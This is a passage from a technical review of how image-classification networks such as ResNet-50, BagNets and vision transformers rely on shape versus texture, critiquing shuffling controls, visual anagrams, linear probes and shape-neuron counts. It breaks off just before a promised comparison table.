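Shuffling also adds a grid of straight borders where unrelated pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues checked whether shuffling left texture intact using two measures, local variance and high-frequency energy, and both gave a perfect score of 1.000. But the formulas cap each score at 1, so the scores would not show any extra fine detail along the borders.

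As a control for the effect of the borders, the researchers copied only the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on images with the borders alone and 6.9% on fully shuffled images. The borders alone therefore caused nearly half the drop in score, although they also interrupt some real contours. A newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, scored 91.1% with the borders and 34.7% after shuffling, so nearly all of its drop came from moving the pieces. The control used grids of 2, 4 and 8 pieces per side, while the main experiment used 3 and 6. The control supports the researchers' view that borders alone cannot explain the results, but the 28% for the basic ResNet-50 probably overstates its dependence on local shape.

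### Matching the strength of the alterations

A fair comparison between texture and shape also requires damaging both equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a representative bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a network that relied equally on the two would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that these measures cannot simply serve as a common scale. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape scores, although the object remains perfectly recognisable. They propose to match alterations by how much they blur the distinctions between categories:

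1. Describe each image by a fixed list of features that record how much detail of various sizes occurs in each region. No neural network is involved.
2. Use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories, for the unaltered and the altered images.
4. Compute the damage as 1 − J_altered / J_unaltered. A value of 0 means that the categories remain as separable as before.

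To disrupt texture, Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur. To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with a distortion that bends the image smoothly and creates no borders. At equal levels of damage, all five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They interpreted this as stronger reliance on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

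The new result also has limitations. Blur weakens contours as well as texture. In a representative setting, the measure of how well the blurred image's gradients matched the original's fell to 0.567, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may be due to lost shape information. Bending keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, so it damages shape differently from scattering them. The researchers also fitted their category space, which had up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 images that supplied the undamaged baseline. Some of the baseline separation is therefore probably due to overfitting, which any alteration would disturb.

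The ranking of texture and local shape thus depends on which alterations researchers use and how they match the strength of those alterations. The large loss from the 6-by-6 shuffle is still evidence that the standard ResNet-50 depends on structure larger than fine surface detail, because the border control leaves much of that loss unexplained.

### The same pieces in a different order

Shuffling a photograph destroys the object, so Doshi and colleagues instead made pairs of images they call visual anagrams. In each pair, the same 16 square pieces form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in the other, for example a wolf and an elephant.

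They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. Each time, the model estimates the noise twice, once for a picture of the first animal and once for the rearranged picture of the second. The researchers undo the rearrangement in the second estimate, combine the two estimates and continue. By the end, the same pieces form the first animal in one layout and the second animal in the other. The final set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, all in a painted style on a grey background.

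The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both animals correctly. Guessing among nine animals would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A network that tallied the contents of the pieces but ignored their order would give both images the same answer and score zero.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 of the 72 pairs). ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8% with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of this ability. The best networks came close to the human score.

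A classifier could in principle identify the animal from the borders between pieces, without using their overall arrangement. BagNets test this possibility because their small windows cover the borders but not the arrangement. Three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.6%, so the borders are unlikely to explain high scores.

Methods that raise shape bias had little effect on the anagram score. Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but nearly the same anagram score, and adversarial training gave a similar result. The improvement measured by REFINED-BIAS after training on stylised images may therefore reflect better use of contours, with little change in how the network combines distant parts.

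The 16.7% score understates accuracy on single images, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. A network that named each image correctly 41% of the time, with independent errors, would get about the same score. Some of ResNet-50's errors may come from the painted style, which is unlike most ImageNet photographs. The captioned web images used to train some other networks probably include many more paintings.

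### Outweighed, redundant or without effect

These results are hard to reconcile with a head that gives shape zero weight, at least for contours. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks put the right category first for an average of 46% of the outline drawings in REFINED-BIAS. The drawings have no colour or surface texture, so a head that ignored contours could not reach that accuracy.

The results on the conflict images are consistent with shape having some weight but usually being outweighed by texture. ResNet-50 behaves much like the two-number classifier with the score 4t + s, which recognises a plain silhouette by its shape and follows the texture when the two disagree. The ratio of the weights cannot be inferred from the shape bias of 22.1%, because texture also covers the background of these images and so has more influence than it would in a photograph.

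Redundancy between cues makes the result for global shape ambiguous. The basic ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, which could mean that it makes little use of the overall layout or that intact parts and textures made up for the loss. Some evidence suggests that cues can substitute for one another. Burgert and colleagues weakened two of three cues (shape, texture and colour) at a time in several collections of photographs. Accuracy was highest when they spared shape, lower when they spared texture and close to zero when they spared colour. However, the filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the best condition did not test shape alone.

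Visual anagrams avoid this ambiguity because both images use identical pieces, and only their arrangement can separate the two answers. ResNet-50 failed on five of six pairs, so it seems to make little use of how parts are arranged. We cannot tell from its answers whether the arrangement is missing from its last layer or present there with little weight. Doshi and colleagues found that, in every layer of ResNet-50, two images made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two images of the same animal. That suggests the representation itself carries only a weak signal of arrangement, but a linear probe can pick out a direction that contributes little to overall similarity.

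## Linear probes for shape in texture-biased networks

To find out whether shape reaches the late layers of texture-biased networks, Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on a frozen AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on central crops of ImageNet photographs. Each layer had one probe for the shape class of the cue-conflict images and another for the texture class. *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann and Kornblith, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the idea with a fabric salesman who classifies an object as "velvet" although he knows it is an armchair, which his answer alone does not show.

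### What the probes recovered

For each probe, the researchers first found a good learning rate, then tried several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each probe trained for 90 passes over roughly 716 images. Its score is the highest accuracy it reached during training, averaged over five splits of the data. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Network and layer | Shape probe | Texture probe | Network's own shape match |
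|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional stage (pool3) | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% |

In AlexNet, probes recovered shape better than texture at every convolutional layer, although their accuracy on texture rose with depth. In ResNet-50 before pooling, they recovered texture better than shape.

Both probes were tested on the same held-out images, and their accuracies add up to more than 100%, so both must have been right on at least 77.9 + 65.6 − 100 = 43.5% of the images for AlexNet and 47.1% for ResNet-50. For those images, the shape class and the texture class could both be decoded from the same activations.

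Only the held-out scores are informative, because every layer in the main comparison has more inputs than the probes had training images. Even those scores are probably a little too high. The researchers report the peak score over training and mention no third set of images, so they seem to have chosen both the stopping point and the weight decay using the held-out images. With 483 held-out images, a score near 66% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Picking the best of many such scores could add a few points, which is too little to raise a probe from chance to 66%.

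### Why the head scores so much lower

ResNet-50's shape probe scored about 50 points higher than the network's own shape match. But the texture probe also scored 36 points higher than the network's texture match (80.9% versus 44.9%). The head relies mostly on texture for these images, so a large gap between probe and head does not by itself mean that the head doesn't use the information.

Part of the gap arises because the images were unfamiliar to the head and its task differed from the probes' task. The head was trained to separate 1,000 classes in ordinary photographs, and its prediction matched neither the shape nor the texture class for 39% of the cue-conflict images. The probes were trained on stylised images to separate only 16 classes.

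The head also gives only one answer per image, so it cannot match both shape and texture, as the two probes together can. Since its answers matched the texture on 44.9% of images, they could have matched the shape on at most 55.1%, however much shape information the head received.

The shape probe was also trained on images that favor ignoring texture. In the cue-conflict set, elephant texture appears on cats, knives and clocks about equally often, so it is almost useless for predicting the shape class. In ordinary photographs the two cues agree, so training a readout on them does much less to separate shape from texture. The probe's success therefore shows that some set of weights can extract the shape label, but not that ordinary training would find them. When Hermann and colleagues retrained AlexNet's head on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network's shape bias hardly changed.

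The ResNet-50 comparison has a further mismatch because the 66.2% comes from the layer before pooling, where the probe could use positional information that the head never receives. The probe after pooling gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same 2,048 values as the head. Its shape accuracy was lower, but the size of the difference appears only in a graph. AlexNet's result does not have this problem because its head receives all 9,216 values of pool3.

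### Photographs the probe had already seen

A more serious problem is how Hermann and colleagues divided the images. They write that the shape probe had to generalise to a different photograph of the same class. But the size of the held-out sets suggests that they held out every image with either a held-out photograph or a held-out texture. This is an inference, because they do not state the rule.

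The rule predicts 480 held-out images, divided roughly as follows:

| Held-out images | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph, new texture | 360 | 75% |
| New photograph, familiar texture | 80 | 17% |
| New photograph, new texture | 40 | 8% |

Under this rule, only a quarter of the held-out images tested whether the shape probe could recognise a new photograph. The other three quarters showed objects from its training set in a new texture. Each of those photographs would have appeared in the training set about five times, with the object in the same place and at the same size. The probe could therefore have scored well by learning where the contours lay in 144 photographs, without learning the general shape of a knife or a bear.

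The texture probe had a harder test than the shape probe. About 83% of its held-out images had a texture source absent from its training set, which contained only two other texture sources per class. The shape probe was trained on nine photographs per class.

The published averages are consistent with very different accuracies on familiar and new photographs. If ResNet-50's shape probe was 80% accurate on familiar photographs, it must have been about 25% accurate on new ones to average 66.2%. If it was 86% accurate on familiar ones, its accuracy on new ones was close to chance. AlexNet's 77.9% could come from 90% on familiar photographs and 42% on new ones, or from 100% and 12%. The real figures may well be less extreme than these.

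The same calculation gives a much higher minimum accuracy for the texture probes. Even if they recognised every familiar texture, they must have been right on at least 77% of the new ones in ResNet-50 and 59% in AlexNet. If the inferred rule is correct, the experiment shows that probes can recognise the texture class from a new texture source, but not how well they recognise the shape class from a new photograph. Separate scores for familiar and new photographs would answer that.

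The split also weakens the comparison between shape and texture within AlexNet. The shape probe had more varied training examples and an easier test, so its higher score (77.9% against 65.6% for texture) doesn't necessarily mean that the layer represents shape better.

People are a poor standard for the texture probes. The volunteers who tried to name the textures got only 14.2% right, far below either network's texture probe. But Geirhos and colleagues had given them 320 practice trials on ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer, and no training on labelled conflict images. The probes trained on about 716 labelled conflict images and had no time limit. Still, the low human score suggests that "texture class" in this experiment is the label of a source image, which people cannot always identify from the picture.

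### How much comes from ImageNet training?

Hermann and colleagues report no probes on an untrained network or probes trained on random labels. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the score a probe can get from contours that merely pass through the layers. Random labels would be most informative if each photograph kept the same arbitrary class across all its textures, as in a control task, because a probe could then classify familiar photographs correctly only by recognising each one.

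The earlier version of the paper includes another experiment that is nearly a baseline. Hermann and Kornblith trained separate copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch for the shape and texture tasks, using the cue-conflict images, the same kind of split, and no ImageNet photographs. Both architectures were substantially more accurate on shape than on texture, and AlexNet also learned shape from fewer images.

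The researchers took this as evidence that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture. Networks that had never been trained on ImageNet also showed the same advantage for shape as the probes on AlexNet, so that advantage may come from the images and the split rather than from anything AlexNet learned in training.

However, the split alone does not guarantee a higher score for shape. A BagNet with windows of 17 by 17 pixels learned texture better than shape from the same images, and the researchers concluded that the shape task requires more global features. Small leftover patches of the object photograph are therefore unlikely to explain the shape scores, but recognising the layout of a familiar photograph would also require global features.

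*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) provides some evidence about untrained networks from a different kind of test, adapted from research on how children learn words. Each trial compared a cue-conflict image with two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The trial counted as a shape decision if the first image's activations in the layer just before the class scores had a higher cosine similarity to those of the same-shape image than to those of the same-texture image.

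An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of trials on the original images. Ten untrained ResNet-50s weakly preferred shape on average. In this test, two images counted as having the same shape only if they came from the same photograph, so their contours lined up exactly. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that untrained networks may be especially sensitive to this pixel overlap.

A linear probe on an untrained network might exploit the same overlap. If most of the held-out photographs resembled ones used to train the probe, it could score far above 6.25% without any learned features in the network. A similarity test can't show how far above, but its result makes the missing untrained-network baseline more important.

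Another experiment in the same study suggests that ImageNet training made the layer more sensitive to shape even when the shapes' pixels did not line up. The experiment used 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes, filled with 16 photographic textures and placed at random positions on a white background. The untrained ResNet-50s now made shape decisions close to 50% of the time, and the trained ResNet-50 made more.

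### Shape becomes harder to decode in the classification layers

In AlexNet, shape accuracy fell through the fully connected layers while texture accuracy rose. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell when the output of the last convolutional layer was pooled. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the classification layers remove shape information.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Hermann and colleagues found this part unconvincing and asked what "remove" meant. The reviewer objected that a final layer cannot alter the representations before it and can only give more weight to one kind of information than another. That is correct for the single linear layer that produces the class scores. But fc6 and fc7 are also representations, and each can lose information from the previous layer, through its weights or by setting negative values to zero. Average pooling also loses information, because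 many different maps have the same mean.

Probe accuracy can fall even when a layer retains shape information, because that information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, or cannot learn to extract from 716 images. In AlexNet, the number of probe inputs also drops from 9,216 to 4,096, but this cannot fully explain the fall, because texture accuracy rose over the same layers.

Some of the decline may also reflect a loss of the layout of particular familiar photographs, rather than of anything general about the shape of a cat or a chair. In pool3, and in ResNet-50 before pooling, each value belongs to a region of the image, so a probe can recognise a familiar photograph by where its contours are. After pooling, a linear probe can no longer do this directly. An untrained network with the same layers would help to separate these effects, because it would also lose the layout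 in pooling.

The reviewer also asked for results from every layer. The final paper reports them for AlexNet, but for ResNet-50 it includes only the two stages around pooling, so the experiment does not show which layer of ResNet-50 makes shape easiest to decode.

### Nearest neighbours mostly share the texture

A linear probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations vary little. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, 10t and s, where t is +1 for elephant texture and −1 for cat texture, and s is the same for shape. Two images with the same texture but different shapes are 2 units apart, while two with the same shape but different textures are 20 apart. Every image is therefore closer to images with its own texture than to images with the other texture, yet a probe that uses only s identifies the shape without error.

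To test for this, Hermann and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours of each cue-conflict image, using the Euclidean distance between activations. They labelled each neighbour according to whether it shared the image's shape class, texture class, both or neither, and gave the image the most common label. They excluded any neighbour made from the same photograph or texture source, so a network could not succeed by recognising a familiar picture.

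| Network trained on ImageNet labels | Shape | Texture | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool3 | 10.2% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, after pooling | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |

In ResNet-50, texture has much more influence than shape on which images are close together, in line with the 2% that Tartaglini and colleagues found. The 4.3% rate of votes for shape is low but probably reflects some shape information. Only about one in twenty of the eligible images shares just the shape class, so five random neighbours would produce a vote for shape well under 1% of the time.

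Distances between AlexNet's activations do not closely reflect either shape or texture. For three quarters of the images, the nearest neighbours mostly shared neither the image's shape class nor its texture class, and the rest were split about equally between shape and texture. Yet linear probes on pool3 recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Distance is therefore a poor guide to what a probe can decode from this layer, even for texture. Pool3 also preserves position, so images of two cats in different parts of the frame can have very different activations.

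ResNet-50 scored 66.2% on the shape probe and 4.3% on the nearest-neighbour test. Plausibly, shape is linearly separable in the network but has little influence on which images lie close together. However, the two tests differ in more than the readout. The probe used the layer before pooling, where position was available, while the neighbour test used the layer after pooling in a slightly different version of the network, ResNet-50 v2. The neighbour test also excluded familiar photographs, which probably made up most of the probe's held-out images. A probe on the pooled layer, scored only on new photographs, would give a cleaner comparison.

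The neighbour test also covered networks trained without class labels, and texture can evidently dominate the distances in these networks. In a ResNet-50 from BigBiGAN, a system that trains an image encoder alongside an image generator, the test favoured shape for 15.9% of images and texture for 34.9%. In another ResNet-50, trained to give similar activations to different crops and greyscale versions of the same photograph, it favoured shape for only 0.3% and texture for 40.8%.

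### Vision transformers

Later comparisons of architectures often measure shape bias from the networks' answers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found a stronger shape bias in vision transformers than in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The highest was 46.4%, for a transformer trained with CLIP. These results do not measure how much shape a probe could recover from either kind of network.

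The similarity test gives a partial view of the layer before the output. Tartaglini and colleagues found that the trained transformers they tested and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 were strongly texture-biased on the original cue-conflict images. When they replaced the textured background with white, the transformers made shape decisions in 70–80% of trials, while ResNet-50 only just favoured shape. The background therefore affects similarity inside the networks as well as their answers. But the shapes in these trials still lined up exactly, so the percentages are hard to compare with a probe's accuracy on new objects.

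*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) is closer to the original experiment and includes some of the controls that experiment lacked. The researchers trained linear probes on 25 frozen vision transformers to decide whether each small patch of a photograph belonged to the main object or the background. This differs from decoding the class of the object's shape, because a probe can locate an object without recognising it.

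The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on held-out photographs in which random textures or colours filled the object and the background, keeping the outline. Unlike the probes of Hermann and colleagues, these could not have learned from the altered images that texture was unreliable. For several networks, accuracy did not fall. It fell substantially for most of the transformers trained to recognise ImageNet objects, but still exceeded what a probe could achieve by assuming that objects are usually near the centre.

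Probes on randomly initialised versions of the same transformers did much worse on ordinary photographs, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. Probes on early layers of the trained networks beat chance on ordinary photographs but fell to about chance on the altered ones, because they had learned something that merely accompanies objects in photographs. Testing only on held-out ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

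The researchers also trained probes on simple images they had made, in which some regions had, for example, convex or symmetrical outlines. These probes could often pick out those regions much better than the probes trained on photographs could. The probes trained on photographs showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions. The layers contained linearly decodable information about symmetry, but the direction that best separated objects from backgrounds in photographs depended little on it. The researchers add that their method cannot show how a network's other abilities depend on the information that the probes find.

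## Reading object outlines and counting shape neurons

A linear probe for the shape class gives one label per image, so it can be right without locating the object. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, instead measured shape as a silhouette, meaning the region an object fills in the image, whatever kind of object it is. They estimated how many units in a layer encode shape and trained small readouts to predict the silhouette from a frozen network's activations.

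### Counting units from pairs of images

The count requires pairs of images that share only shape or only texture. Islam and colleagues took single-object photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with a class label for every pixel, and used style transfer to repaint each one in five textures. A same-shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a same-texture pair is two photographs of different classes in one texture.

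If a unit responds to shape, its value on one image of a shape pair should help to predict its value on the other. Call the two values of unit i z_i^a and z_i^b. Their correlation over many pairs is

ρ_i = Cov(z_i^a, z_i^b) / √(Var(z_i^a) · Var(z_i^b))

and it sets a lower limit on their mutual information:

MI(z_i^a, z_i^b) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ_i²)

A correlation of 0.6, for example, guarantees at least 0.32 bits of mutual information, but only if each unit's values follow a Gaussian distribution. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) gives a counterexample in which nearly all the pairs of values lie at one point and the few others cluster around a second. The correlation can then approach 1 while the mutual information stays close to zero. A unit that is inactive on most images and responds strongly to a few may be closer to this case than to a Gaussian.

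The bound motivates the method, but the count itself uses only the correlations. Let s be the average correlation over shape pairs, t the average over texture pairs and N the number of units. A softmax then divides the units between shape, texture and a "residual" with a fixed score of 1:

shape units = N · e^s / (e^s + e^t + e^1)

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) devised this formula in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* to decide how much of a representation to reserve for each concept. They write the scores as sums over units, but sums that large would make the softmax give practically every unit to the highest score. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) applied the method to video in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They give the baseline score as 1, which implies that the scores are averages over units.

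The figure of 349 shape units is a share of a total. The formula doesn't classify individual units, so there is no list of 349 shape units. Esser and colleagues stress that networks spread each concept over many units and that a single unit helps represent several.

The table shows the results for the last stage of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units, and for a BagNet with 9-pixel windows. The correlations are not in the paper but can be calculated from the counts by reversing the softmax, for example s = 1 + ln(shape units / residual units).

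| Network and training images | Shape units | Texture units | Implied s | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |

Training on stylised images raised the number of shape neurons by about half and cut the number of texture neurons by almost a third. The network that had a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet lost most of the gain in shape neurons.

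### How many shape units a network without shape would have

BagNets are a useful control because their features cannot span an extended outline. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each position in the last layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier turns the 2,048 features of each patch into evidence for every class, and the network averages the evidence over all patches. The network ignores where the patches are, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, the version with 17-pixel patches matched AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet (80.5%), and the one with 33-pixel patches reached 87.6%.

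Some ordinary networks behave similarly. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of images with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserved local features, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a class score add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks combined distant patches more.

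BagNet-9 still scores 276 shape units, or 79% of ResNet-50's count. This count comes mostly from the formula. If a layer's units were uncorrelated over both kinds of pair, s and t would be zero, and the softmax would assign 1 / (1 + 1 + e) of them to shape, or 434 of 2,048, which is more than ResNet-50 gets.

ResNet-50 and BagNet-9 fall below 434 because their texture scores are high and their shape scores are negative. A negative shape score means a photograph that excites a unit in one texture tends to excite it less than average in another. This probably happens because each shape pair uses two different textures out of five. If the first texture strongly excites a unit, the second comes from the other four, which excite it less on average. For a unit that responds only to texture, this gives a correlation of −1/4 when all pairs are equally common.

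The lowest possible shape score is therefore about −0.25, not zero. BagNet-9 scores about 0.03 above that minimum, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 about 0.19 and the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images about 0.59. Measured from the minimum, the scores of the two ImageNet-trained networks differ by a factor of five or six, although their counts differ by only a quarter. This calculation depends on an inference about how the researchers scaled the scores and drew the pairs, but the result is consistent with BagNet-9's design.

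The same floor appears in the original work by Esser and colleagues. They applied the formula to a classifier of coloured digits that had learned to ignore colour. The formula still assigned 11 of the classifier's 64 dimensions to colour, a count that corresponds to a correlation of about zero.

Kowal and colleagues also propose a measure without a softmax. It counts a unit as encoding a property only if the unit's correlation for that property exceeds 0.5, so a unit that ignored shape would add nothing to the shape count. It has separate categories for units that encode both properties and units that encode neither.

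### Drawing the object

To recover silhouettes, Islam and colleagues froze a network and trained a readout of one or three convolutional layers on its last feature maps. In one version of the task, the readout classifies each pixel as object or background. In the other, semantic segmentation, it also predicts the object's class at each pixel.

Intersection-over-union measures how well a predicted region matches the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. If the object and the predicted mask each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. The mean version (mIoU) averages the scores of all classes, normally including the background.

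An empty mask, which marks every pixel as background, still scores above zero on this measure. If objects fill a quarter of the pixels, it would score 75% on background and 0% on objects, for an mIoU of 37.5. In the naming task, with 20 object classes plus background, the same mask would score only 3.6.

| ResNet-50 | Outline, 1 layer | Outline, 3 layers | Naming, 1 layer | Naming, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
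| Untrained, frozen | 48.0 | 58.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 | 50.9 | 61.6 |
| Trained together with the readout | 80.2 | 82.2 | 62.7 | 68.1 |

A three-layer readout on the ImageNet network came within 2.4 points of a network trained specifically for the task. Islam and colleagues concluded that an ImageNet-trained network contains almost all the information needed to segment objects. This depends on the depth of the readout, because the frozen ImageNet features close 90% of the gap between the untrained network and the fully trained one with three layers, but only 70% with one.

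Part of the readout's score comes from its two extra layers, which add 9.2 points on the ImageNet network and 10.0 on the untrained one. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters combine information from a 7-by-7 neighbourhood of the feature map, so the readout can assemble an outline from fragments that the network never joined. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) runs a similar test on other frozen networks with a heavier decoder, which makes it even harder to separate the network's contribution from the decoder's.

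Part of the score may also come from where objects usually appear in images. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) trained a one-layer readout to predict how far each point lay from the left edge of the image. With frozen features from a ResNet-152, the rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on a blank white image. When the readout was given the photographs directly instead of the features, the correlation was 0.01. The researchers traced the position signal to the zeros that convolutional layers add around the border. A readout for outlines could use this signal to place the object near the middle of the image. Islam, Kowal and colleagues report no baseline that uses position alone.

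The outline readout works on ResNet-50's feature maps before average pooling removes positions, so even a perfect readout would give little evidence about what the network's head can use. The count of shape neurons is more relevant, because Kowal and colleagues describe computing it after the pooling.

### Ordinary photographs and stylised ones

On ordinary photographs, the texture-biased network gave better outlines than the shape-biased one. On stylised versions of the photographs the order was reversed.

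| ResNet-50 trained on | Outline, ordinary | Naming, ordinary | Outline, stylised | Naming, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

Each network did better on the kind of image it had trained on. The network that chooses texture most of the time was the best of the three for outlining objects in ordinary photographs. A network's answers to conflict images are therefore a poor guide to how well a readout can outline objects in ordinary photographs.

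The 45.7 is low, but the outline may still be present in the ImageNet network's response to stylised images. The researchers apparently trained the readouts on ordinary photographs and tested them on stylised ones without retraining. A readout that had learned to find animals partly by their fur would fail when the fur disappeared, even if the contours were still in the features. Hermann and colleagues trained their linear probes on conflict images, which avoids this problem but teaches the probe to ignore texture.

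Islam and colleagues also use the gap between outlining and naming scores as an approximate measure of shape information that a network has not connected to a class, but the gap cannot measure this because the two scores have different baselines. On stylised images, the ImageNet network scored 45.7 for outlines and 8.5 for naming, a gap of 37.2 points. If objects fill a quarter of the image, an empty mask scores 37.5 for outlines and 3.6 for naming, which is already a gap of 33.9 points. The network trained on stylised images has exactly the same gap (60.3 − 26.4), although it is far better than an empty mask at both tasks.

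### Where and when the outline appears

The results for successive stages of ResNet-50 are better evidence that success at outlining objects does not always go with success at naming them. These readouts have one layer, and the last two columns describe the ImageNet-trained network.

| Stage | Shape units, ImageNet | Shape units, Stylized ImageNet | Outline | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
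| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

Between stages 4 and 5, the outline score stays the same while the naming score rises by 17 points. The last stage evidently makes each region's class easier to extract, but not its boundary. The last stage's maps are also coarser, which limits how precisely a readout can trace outlines. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the outline score to 77.3, so the earlier stages contain some boundary detail that the readout could not get from the last stage alone.

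Both measures are close to their baselines in the early stages, although Islam and colleagues describe the amount of shape there as surprising. The softmax would assign about 12.5% shape units to a layer that responded only to texture, which is the figure for stage 1. The outline score for stage 1 is 44.7, lower than the 48.0 from the last layer of an untrained network. Training on stylised images noticeably changed the count of shape units only in the last two stages.

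The researchers also applied the count to AlexNet. Its shape share was highest at pool3 (21.7%) and fell to 18.8% in fc6 and 18.0% in fc7, while the texture share rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in the fully connected layers using linear probes. Unlike the probes, the count has no trained readout that could have learned to recognise familiar photographs. Some of the fall occurs because the softmax lowers the shape share when texture rises, but the implied shape correlation also fell, from about 0.08 to −0.05.

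To follow shape during training, the researchers fitted new readouts to a ResNet-50 every five epochs (passes through ImageNet). After 10 of 90 epochs, the outline score was 77.1, or 97% of its final 79.4, and the naming score was 52.9, or 88% of its final 60.0. The researchers concluded that the network learns most of the shape early and a small but significant part of the naming later. But the untrained network already scored 58.0 on outlines and 6.0 on naming. Measured from those scores, the first 10 epochs account for 89% of the improvement in outlines and 87% of the improvement in naming, so both appear early, with little sign that one precedes the other.

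Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, tracked the share of shape units in a ResNet-18 as it learned CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a fifth of the training labels scrambled. During the first 41 epochs, this share rose and fell with the test error (correlation 0.78). The correlation was only 0.13 on CIFAR-100, and it was −0.56 when they scrambled 60% of the labels. They call this share the network's "shape bias", but did not test how the network classifies conflict images.

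### Removing units before the readout

Islam and colleagues tested whether their "shape units" matter for segmentation. They ranked units by how much information they shared across shape pairs or texture pairs, kept only the top few per cent and trained new readouts on those. The top shape units gave better results than the top texture units in the network trained on stylised images, but worse results in the ImageNet network, even for drawing outlines. They interpret this as evidence that each network relies on a different kind of unit. The result also suggests that the ranking does not identify the units most useful for locating an object's boundary.

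In a further experiment, they left the readouts unchanged and set the top 100, 200 or 300 units of each kind to zero. They report that removing shape units hurt the shape-biased network more than the texture-biased one.

The two networks' starting scores are not comparable. With no units removed, the ImageNet network's scores in the table are 70.6 for outlines and 50.9 for naming, which are its scores with a one-layer readout. The scores for the network trained on stylised images are 76.4 and 53.7, which match those for a three-layer readout. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information*, later reported one-layer naming scores of 49.6 for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 40.0 for one trained on stylised images. The second network's starting naming score should therefore have been around 40, not 53.7, if the experiment used one-layer readouts throughout.

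This would explain why the removal of any 100 units seems so damaging to the network trained on stylised images. Its naming score drops to 37.1 without the top shape units, 39.2 without the top texture units and 37.3 without the top residual units. From a starting value of 40, all three losses would be small. A comparison between 100 and 300 removed units avoids the doubtful starting values:

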